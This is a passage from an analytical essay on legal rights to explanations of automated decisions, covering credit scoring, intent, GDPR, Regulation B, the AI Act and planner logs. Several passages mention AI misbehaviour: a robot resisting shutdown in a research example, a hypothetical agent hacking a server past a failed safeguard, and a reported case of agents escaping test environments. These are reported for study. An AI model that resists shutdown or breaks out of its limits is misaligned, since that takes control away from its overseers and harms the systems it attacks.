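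The lender's reasons have mattered more since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B. The new commentary, which NCLC quotes, still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. Whether the lender broke the rule therefore depends on how the postcode got into the model. Someone at the lender may have put it there to keep the minority out. The lender may have tested the model, noticed the effect and gone ahead because the model made money. Or a training program may have selected the postcode from hundreds of inputs without anyone checking. The model's reasoning is the same in all three cases, so an account of it can show that the postcode caused the refusal, but not how the postcode came to be used.

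The hard case is a lender that noticed the effect and went ahead. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs, though legislators must have known that nearly all veterans were men. The Court held that the Constitution forbids choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, but not "in spite of" it. If courts read the Bureau's rule the same way, proof that the lender knew about the effect wouldn't be enough to show a violation.

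To find out what a company intended, courts look at the events leading up to a decision, departures from its usual procedure, and what the people involved said at the time. For a lender, this evidence is found in emails, design documents and test results, and seldom in the model itself. The CFPB now wants evidence of this kind. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency told Congress it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

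The people with discriminatory motives may not have worked on the system. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applications using its past admissions files. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had. An account of the program's reasoning could have revealed the bias, but any intention to discriminate would have belonged to the selectors, years earlier.

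Courts may still overturn the Bureau's rule. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows claims without proof of intent. Briefing in one challenge runs until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*), and a second suit was filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the loan were a mortgage, the applicant could also sue under the Fair Housing Act without proving intent. She would still have to identify the policy that caused the disparity, so she would want to know about the postcode.

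### Public bodies

English courts can overturn a public body's decision if the body relied on irrelevant considerations, ignored relevant ones, or used a power for a purpose that Parliament didn't intend. The standard example, which the Court of Appeal repeated in the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, is a school that dismisses a teacher for having red hair. Dismissal is one of the school's lawful options, so only the reason for it is wrong.

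In 1993 Somerset County Council banned stag hunting on land it owned in the Quantock Hills, largely because councillors thought hunting cruel. The council held the land under a power to benefit its area. In *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings* (1995), the Court of Appeal ruled against the ban because the councillors hadn't considered whether it would benefit the area. The court didn't rule that the council could never ban hunting there.

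Since 2015, an English court must normally refuse a remedy for an error in a decision if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without it. If a benefits model gave a tiny weight to something irrelevant, the claimant would need to know whether that weight changed the result, which a list of the factors the model used wouldn't show.

In the United States, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) is close to a real version of the two credit models. While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought some of its shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company. The Commission thought that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that they didn't, and wouldn't consider whether some other ground might support the order. The Commission then reached the same result for the same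 managers and shares, this time relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court judges an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so the reasons given nine months late in *Regents* didn't count. The Court in *Regents* allowed an agency to elaborate on its original reasons but not to add new ones. If an agency was sued and then ran a tool to explain an AI system's output, it could argue that the explanation was an elaboration. That argument would fail if the explanation were plausible but not faithful. Even a faithful explanation might not be enough, because a ground that no official knew about at the time may not be the agency's.

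An agency can also lose because its stated reason is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that a Commerce Secretary could reasonably add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court found the reason contrived and sent the decision back.

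That case was unusual, because American courts normally rely on the official record and don't inquire into officials' private thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. Anyone who demands an account of what went on inside an AI system is therefore asking for more than a court would ordinarily ask of a civil servant.

### Intent and knowledge

Criminal law ranks states of mind, and Ashton (2021) sets out the usual order in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. *Direct intent*, the highest, means aiming at a result. *Oblique intent* means knowing that a result is virtually certain to accompany what you are aiming at. Recklessness and negligence rank below both. In the textbook example of oblique intent, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb goes off, and in English law that can be enough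 for murder.

The probabilities that matter here are the ones the defendant assigned, even if they are as badly wrong as the car's 0.03. A defendant can also intend an unlikely result. An assassin who tries a very long shot and happens to hit intended to kill.

Nobody can observe a person's intent, so juries infer it. The trial judge in *R v Moloney* told jurors that they couldn't "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, and had to go by his actions, his words and the circumstances. *Operational Agency* (2026) says courts may also infer a company's intent from the combined conduct and knowledge of its employees, even if no single employee is culpable, though American courts disagree about how far to take this. It argues that an AI system's goals could be treated like a corporate policy, so that a reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence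 of an intent to infringe.

Ashton thinks that courts could judge intent better in software than in people, because an expert can look inside software. How much the expert can learn depends on how the system was built. Some older systems were built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so an expert can read their intentions directly. Learned systems often have no explicit intentions to read, and some never explicitly predict the results of their actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes studying such systems through the probabilities of the outcomes they bring about, but concludes only that a system can show *evidence* of intending something.

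### Alternatives and aims

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness needs only alternatives, probabilities and costs, but their definition of intention requires knowing what the agent wants. The idea is that an agent intended a result if it would not have bothered to act had the result been bound to happen anyway.

Let *a* be the action taken and *u* the agent's utility, a number for how much it values what happens. Let *R* be the set of alternative actions used for comparison, and let $O_a$ stand for some outcomes *O*, fixed as they would be if the agent did *a*. The agent intends to affect *O* if

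$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a' \in R} \mathbb{E}[u(a', O_a)]$$

and no smaller part of *O* would satisfy this by itself. The left side is the expected value of acting. The right side is the expected value of the best alternative if the agent got those outcomes for free.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. In one version, Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and doesn't care whether Sibella dies. In the other, he values each death at 50. In both, he values going to prison at −200. Suppose the bomb would certainly kill both Rufus and Sibella, and Louis has a 10% chance of going to prison, which lowers the plan's expected value by 20.

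| What happens | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| He plants the bomb | 80 | 80 |
| He does nothing and both live | 0 | 0 |
| He does nothing and Rufus dies anyway | 100 | 50 |
| He does nothing and Sibella dies anyway | 0 | 50 |
| He does nothing and both die anyway | 100 | 100 |

An options record would contain only the first two rows, which are the same in both versions. The other rows differ. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, Rufus's death by other means makes the bomb pointless, so he intends to kill Rufus and not Sibella. If he wants both dead, the bomb becomes pointless only if both die by other means, so he intends to kill both.

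Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also don't count an action as intended if it was the only one possible, such as an epileptic seizure. Which alternatives go into *R* can change what a person is found to have intended. They imagine a man who can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to save his shoes, since he would have saved Tom and Jim if the shoes had been safe.

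The same test works on the lender with the postcode model. If the debt model had been available but would also have shut out the minority, would the lender still have preferred the postcode model? If it would have been just as happy with the debt model, it intended to exclude them. If it would still have wanted the postcode model for the profit, the exclusion was a side effect. A court or regulator needs to know about the rejected debt model to pose this question, but it can't answer the question without also knowing the lender's aims.

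The definition still needs changes. In the first version, it doesn't count Louis as intending Sibella's death, though he knew the bomb would kill her. Ashton (2021) adds such side effects to the model in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that the definition can also imply that agents intend things they don't believe they can influence. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good as the one it chose, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. They show that one can sometimes test this from behaviour alone. If a coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off, one can make switching it off impossible and see whether it stops resisting. This works if the robot always adapts its behaviour optimally, but a robot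 that kept resisting out of habit would wrongly appear not to have intended to stay switched on.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have done something else, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But he accepts an implicit aim, which requires only that the agent had another action it expected to be less likely to cause the result. If he is right, a record of options that includes the system's own predictions could prove direct intent without an account of the system's aims.

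I doubt that this can work as a definition. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. The car was less likely to be destroyed if Bob didn't start the fire, so by Ashton's test he aimed to destroy it. By the same test, a car that drives at 30 mph when it could drive at 20 aims at every injury that the extra speed makes more likely. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting what courts do, and it seems about right as a description of how they *infer* aims. If someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires, a court can infer his aim without evidence of his motives. The inference is much weaker when the action also has an obvious innocent purpose, as lending and driving do.

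### Cases nobody has tested

A regulator deciding whether to allow a credit model cares more about its future decisions than about one past refusal. The two credit models gave the same decision for the first applicant but give different decisions for people very like her.

| Applicant | Debt model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| The original applicant | 0.62, refuse | 0.62, refuse |
| The same applicant after repaying $9,000 | 0.71, approve | 0.62, refuse |
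| The same applicant after moving to another area | 0.62, refuse | 0.80, approve |
| Her neighbour, who has no debts | 0.80, approve | 0.62, refuse |

Anyone who knows how the models work can fill in the whole table without running them, but the log of the first decision supplies only the top row.

A longer log would help if it included each applicant's details, but perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose that every past applicant from those postcodes owed $18,000 and that nobody else owed anything. The two models would have agreed about every applicant, so nobody could tell them apart even from a million entries. A decision on a debt-free applicant from one of those postcodes would reveal the difference. Debt and neighbourhood are rarely linked this closely in real data, but they are often correlated, and a log is least useful for the combinations it hardly contains.

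A regulator with access to the model could run it on a debt-free neighbour, but only if someone thought to test that case. The same is true of the peacock on the English country lane. A true account of the reasoning covers cases that nobody has thought of and suggests which ones to test.

Legal reasons can also apply to other cases. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that someone who gives a reason typically states a rule broader than the decision itself. A loan officer who tells an applicant "your debts are too high" implies the same about everyone with similar debts. She may then feel bound to apply that rule to the next applicant, even if it wasn't quite her real reason the first time. A model isn't bound in this way by its stated reason. The reason supports predictions only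 if it is true, and only until somebody retrains the model or new cases differ in ways the account doesn't cover.

### Whose state of mind

One objection is that a machine may have no motive to find. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that, on the traditional view, an AI agent can't be guilty of a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity and knowledge. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar worry by arguing that agents have goals in the purely behavioural sense that they act in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can use such goals because it requires only a utility function, not feelings. It is unclear whether a court would accept them as intent.

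A court often won't have to examine the system's reasoning, because it can look to the people involved. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses, a cryptocurrency exchange lost its market data, and a trading program sold at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they were based on a mistake and that the seller must have known this. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known when he set the price nine months before the trades. The exchange could not prove he had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, so its argument failed.

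*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) extends this approach to machine learning. People choose what a system optimises, what data it learns from and where it operates, so a court can trace their intentions at each stage and divide responsibility accordingly. This seems right but incomplete, because the programmer in *Quoine* had written the price himself, whereas perhaps nobody at the lender chose the 0.18. Hilbert also mentions an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. The designers meant no harm, so an inquiry into their motives would have missed the problem. An account of what the algorithm relied on would have exposed it. Hilbert concedes that the framework does not yet explain how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

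*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) raises a different objection. The law makes people give reasons partly because they decide more carefully when they worry about their reputations and what a reviewer will think. A model doesn't worry about anything, so the requirement loses much of its benefit. That is right about the model, but some of the benefit remains because the model's owners can worry. A lender that expects a court to see what its model relies on has a reason to check, before using the model, whether it relies on postcodes. And a claimant who needs to prove why she was refused a loan can use a true account of the model's reasoning whether or not it made anybody more careful.

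### Changing one input

Some discrimination cases need hardly any account of reasoning. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay and she did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that its motive was irrelevant because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman. The US Supreme Court used a similar test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), considering whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's decision.

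A court doesn't always need to understand a model before it can find discrimination. If sex is an input, an expert can change it and run the model again. That test doesn't work on the postcode model, which has no ethnicity input to change. Changing the postcode would raise the score to 0.80, which proves that the postcode made the difference, but not that it stands in for ethnicity or that anyone meant it to. And if a model took off 0.18 for high debts or for the postcode, but only once if both applied, changing the postcode of an applicant with high debts would leave her at 0.62. The postcode would appear not to matter, although her debt-free neighbour would be refused because of it.

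## Which kind of explanation do current laws require?

The applicant whom both lenders refused can't sue over her postcode until she finds out that it mattered. In *Foster*, the prosecutors' notes took nearly twenty years to come out. Several laws now give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision without going to trial. Almost all of these laws require reasons, though in very different amounts of detail, and hardly any require a list of alternatives.

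### A phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to know what personal data an organisation holds on them. If the organisation uses that data to make a significant decision about them by purely automated means, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

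A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the agency gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and refused to explain further because of trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had disclosed nothing more, so CK went to court again.

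The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get at least her own data, the formula behind the score, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what it told her.

The Court of Justice required a less technical explanation. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a customer couldn't be expected to follow either. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from giving an explanation. If the real assessment had differed from the one behind the "very good" score, the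 agency also had to explain the difference.

This is a right to a reasoning explanation, and the word "actually" seems to mean the explanation must be faithful. An agency that described a sensible procedure it hadn't used would break the law. But the ruling doesn't give CK a right to a list of alternatives, so she can't demand to know which other scoring methods the agency rejected, or whether the operator thought of asking her for a deposit.

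The ruling does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to establish that the decision really rested on the information she received. The Court of Justice replied that she could verify her own data under another part of Article 15. But the data can be right while the agency's account of how it used them is wrong. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the agency's explanation was so bad, and a more plausible false explanation might have satisfied her.

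### Changing the data

The Court of Justice suggested that a national court could find a simple explanation sufficient, one that tells someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation would work well for the two lenders. The lender with the debt model could tell the applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed $10,000 or less, and that a loan officer would have looked at her case if she had owed a little more. The lender with the postcode model would have to tell her that it would have approved her if she had lived at another address.

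Knowing how to get a yes next time doesn't show that this time's no was wrong, though, and the main purpose of the right, according to the Court, is to let people contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals and similar methods can show at most that a model makes errors somewhere near the applicant's case. They identify better grounds for reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

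- The data are wrong. If the applicant really owes $8,000, the debt model should have given her 0.72 and approved her.
- The model ignores something decisive. She may have just sold a flat and be about to pay off everything she owes.
- Equally good models disagree about her. Her debt-free neighbour scores 0.80 on one model and 0.62 on the other. If both have predicted past repayments equally well, the lender that refused him can hardly claim that the evidence required it.

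Disagreement between models is information about the options the lender had when it chose a model, since the model itself produces only one score for the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people already have some legal rights to evidence of these kinds. They plainly do when the evidence concerns wrong data. It is harder to see how a right to the procedure "actually applied" could cover a model that the lender never applied, or perhaps never built.

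### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must instead give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

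A judge may therefore see far more than the customer. The formula is too complicated to count as an explanation for CK, but a judge with an expert's help could use it to test the explanation she received. The judge could also see other people's scores, which the Vienna expert wanted for the same purpose. This partly makes up for the explanation being hard to check, but only if somebody brings a case.

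In lawsuits over stolen or misused trade secrets, an EU directive lets the judge limit who sees the documents and attends the hearings, but at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers must have access. The Court of Justice set no such minimum for claims like CK's, but it repeated that protecting secrets shouldn't lead to a refusal to give the person any information.

### Reasons for refusing credit

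Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumers the right to receive from lenders "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness". The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. National laws implementing the directive apply from 20 November 2026, including Ireland's, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), and Greece's, according to Bernitsas' *Greece's New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026). Germany's law took effect on the same date and adds rights to explanation and review for automated decisions, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). The new rules also cover loans under €200 and many buy-now-pay-later deals, which the old rules excluded.

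The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal. The explanation is part of a right to human intervention, which also lets the consumer give the lender her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She doesn't get a list of what else the lender could have offered, such as a smaller loan.

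Article 18(3) requires lenders to base the assessment on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and bars them from using data on ethnicity or information from social networks. A postcode isn't obviously a financial circumstance. The lender with the postcode model would have to explain that it refused the applicant a loan because of where she lived, and she could use that explanation to argue that the lender had broken Article 18(3), another part of the same article.

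Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that technical explanations fail consumers even when they are accurate. If a lender tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards their rejection, the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to count age at all. Górski therefore reads the right to an explanation broadly, so that the lender must also give a legal justification. This would help only if the lender still had to give the technical explanation. A lender that could choose would often prefer the justification, which it can write without looking at the model.

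American lenders have had a narrower duty since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific "principal reason(s)" or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. So the lender with the postcode model would have to give the postcode as a reason, but could do so in three or four words.

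For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 45 |
| Debts | 20 | 34 | 30 |
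| Years in current job | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 90 | 101 | 113 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 14 points behind on debts and 2 on income. Compared with everybody, she is 10 points behind on debts and 15 on income. If the lender gives one reason, it can truthfully write "debts" or "income", depending on which comparison it uses. Lipton's point about foils applies here, but the applicant never learns which foil, or comparison group, the lender used.

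The CFPB has since withdrawn its guidance on how this duty applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said lenders owed applicants specific and accurate reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. This in effect barred lenders from refusing people with a model they couldn't explain. A 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the official sample form when the real reason wasn't listed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 circular in the same group of withdrawals.

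Neither withdrawal changed Regulation B, so lenders must still state their principal reasons. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test doesn't appear to change this duty either. The CFPB's abstract of the rule mentions disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes. If anything, the notice now matters more, since a false reason on it can be evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

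### When a person makes the final decision

Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the rest. The recruiter's involvement may take the decision outside the GDPR's right, which covers only purely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and of the decision's "main elements".

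This wording requires less than the Court of Justice did in CK's case. The employer could explain the system's role by describing the ranking and the cut-off at 20. It might also have to disclose whether the recruiter could look further down the list, which gives a little information about options. The "main elements" could be the factors that put someone in 150th place, or just the recruiter's reasons for stopping at 20. On the narrower reading, a rejected applicant would learn almost nothing about why the software ranked her where it did.

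Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, which the consumer credit directive covers.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act, but the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is not in those sections. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

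However, Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. It applies from 2 December 2027 for hiring, benefits and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that anyone can read the list without Article 6.

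Article 111 is a bigger problem for the rejected applicant. Under its amended text, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. That seems to exempt nearly every hiring system now in use, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Unless a court reads these provisions differently, an applicant rejected in December 2026 can't rely on Article 86.

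The GDPR could also change, because a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### Public bodies

The Dutch Council of State came closer to requiring an account of choices in May 2017. The government used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen farms and other projects would deposit on protected nature sites, and relied on the results when granting permits. Objectors couldn't see the assumptions behind the calculations. The court ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind them in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that people could challenge the decisions on an equal footing.

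The "choices" in this ruling are those of the people who designed and used the software, such as how far from a farm the program should keep counting nitrogen. A list of these choices doesn't show which alternatives the designers rejected, but once a choice is public, an objector's expert can usually work out some alternatives, rerun the calculation and see whether the result would still support the permit. None of this requires knowing what happened inside the program in a particular case. The nearest American equivalent is the rule on considering alternatives in *State Farm* and *Regents*.

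French law requires more detail about the individual case. On request, a public body that used an algorithm to reach a decision about someone must explain how much and in what way the algorithm contributed. It must also disclose the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights applied to that person's situation, and the operations carried out. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, added that the body responsible must have enough control over the algorithm to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed the person's case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval can't be the sole basis for an individual administrative decision.

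The ban on self-revision, read literally, applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. Many machine-learning models don't, because developers fix the weights before release. But a public body might be unable to explain in detail how a fixed model with millions of weights treated one person, in which case the Constitutional Council's demand for control would seem to exclude that model too. The Council also treated trade secrets more strictly than the Court of Justice later did. If a public body can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base an individual decision on that algorithm alone.

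### Serious incidents

After an accident or a security breach, the explanation goes to a regulator, which can handle more detail than a phone customer can. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, these reports should include the dates, the harm, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis should cover the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed or bypassed safeguards.

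This is a request for causes, but a fairly shallow answer could meet it. Suppose a model working as an agent breaks into another company's server. Its provider could report the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and the filter that should have blocked them, without finding out why the model tried to break in when other models with the same instructions didn't. The code also doesn't expressly call for a list of the lawful ways the agent could have finished its task, though an investigator would surely want one. The deadlines don't encourage deep research either. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

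According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly starting that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web has reported that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

The 2026 amendments give the AI Office stronger powers over many systems built on general-purpose models. The European Union can now impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day that the company fails to provide "correct or complete answers or explanations" during an inspection. This wording does not limit inspectors to asking about a system's reasons. They could ask which alternatives the system had, which ones it evaluated and what made it choose, if they know to ask these questions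 separately.

### Who has the evidence

The phone operator that refused CK probably couldn't have explained her score, because Dun & Bradstreet had calculated it. The Court of Justice had already addressed this problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, about a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision whenever the lender draws strongly on it. The agency had argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. Under that reading, the bank would have owed the applicant an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that had the explanation would have owed her nothing.

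The consumer credit directive reopens part of the gap because it places the duty to explain on the lender. A lender that buys its scores can describe its own cut-offs and how much weight it gives the score, but it needs the credit agency's help to explain how the score was calculated. Without that help, the applicant has to put together an explanation from two companies, using two different laws.

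Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the user of the system must again provide the explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that an employer that bought its hiring software would depend on what the developer put in the instructions for use. But the developer's duty to supply those instructions comes from Article 13, which is one of the postponed provisions. So if Article 86 already applies, employers may have to provide explanations for sixteen months before developers have to supply the instructions.

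The provider has to report incidents, but if a customer runs the model on its own servers, the customer has the record of the inputs and the agent's actions. With a learned model, there may also be no explanation to hand over until someone extracts one from the weights.

The table sets out what each rule requires. The right-hand column describes the minimum, and a court or regulator can often obtain more.

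| Rule | Who explains to whom | Options or reasoning | Depth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision, including some scoring agencies, to the person affected | Reasoning | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain terms; the effect of changing the data may be enough |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | Reasoning | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
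| Regulation B (US) | Lender to applicant | Reasoning | A few specific factors, with no account of how they counted |
| AI Act, Article 86 (in doubt before December 2027) | User of the system to the person affected | Mainly the organisation's reasoning | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Dutch *AERIUS* ruling | Public body to anyone affected | The designers' choices, with data and assumptions | Enough to challenge the calculation |
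| French rules on public algorithms | Public body to the person affected | Reasoning | Data, parameters, weights and operations in the individual case |
| EU code of practice on general-purpose models (voluntary) | Provider to the AI Office | Reasoning | Chain of events, root cause and contributing factors |
| AI Office inspections | Company to the AI Office | Either, if inspectors ask | Correct and complete answers |

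## Which systems can list the options they had?

Inspectors from the AI Office can ask a company which alternatives its system had. Some companies could answer from a stored file. Others would have to run the system again many times, and might no longer have what they need to do it.

Classifiers can list their options most easily. Their options are their labels, which they already score, so the company only has to store the scores along with the winning label. The list may still be too short for a court's purposes. For example, if the developers of a car's recogniser never gave it a label for wheelchairs, the logs won't include wheelchairs among the options.

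### Planners and search programs

A typical vehicle planner generates many candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point. It discards any that break a fixed rule, such as leaving the road, and gives each of the others a cost. A simple version of the cost is

$$J = w_r r + w_d d + w_b b$$

where *r* is the estimated chance of a collision, *d* is the delay in seconds, *b* is the harshness of the braking, and the designers set the three weights. The car starts to follow the cheapest trajectory, and a fraction of a second later the planner does it all again.

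Suppose the weights are 100, 2 and 1, and the car is approaching something it takes for a bag.

| Candidate | *r* | *d* | *b* | Cost | Cost if the risk weight were 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Ease off | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Brake hard | 0.002 | 2 | 4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

A log of this decision would show which options the planner considered, how it ranked them and how close the result was. It would also give part of the reasoning. The designers set the risk weight at 100, and any weight above 115 would have made the car slow down, so the outcome depended on their choice. But the log wouldn't explain the 0.03, which depends on how a learned recogniser classified the object.

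Waymo recalled its cars in 2024 because they could hit utility poles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, this could happen when the pole was in the car's intended path, the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, and the perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". An investigator who found that score in a log would have a good idea why the car didn't avoid the pole, but not why the system had given the pole a low score.

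Game-playing programs keep similar numbers. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. For each move, the program stores a visit count *N* (how often it has explored the move) and a value *Q* (the average result it found there). In a common version, it next explores the move with the highest

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

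where *P* is a neural network's first guess at how promising the move is and *c* is a constant. Moves with good results get more visits, and the second term makes the program try moves it has neglected. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

Visit counts are about the best evidence of consideration that any system produces. If one move has 900 visits and another has five, the program considered both but barely considered the second, so its estimate of the second move's value is unreliable. A move with no visits was available but not considered. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that astonished commentators. DeepMind's researchers later found that the program had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, but the search had explored the move anyway and rated it highly.

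### Asking for a different plan

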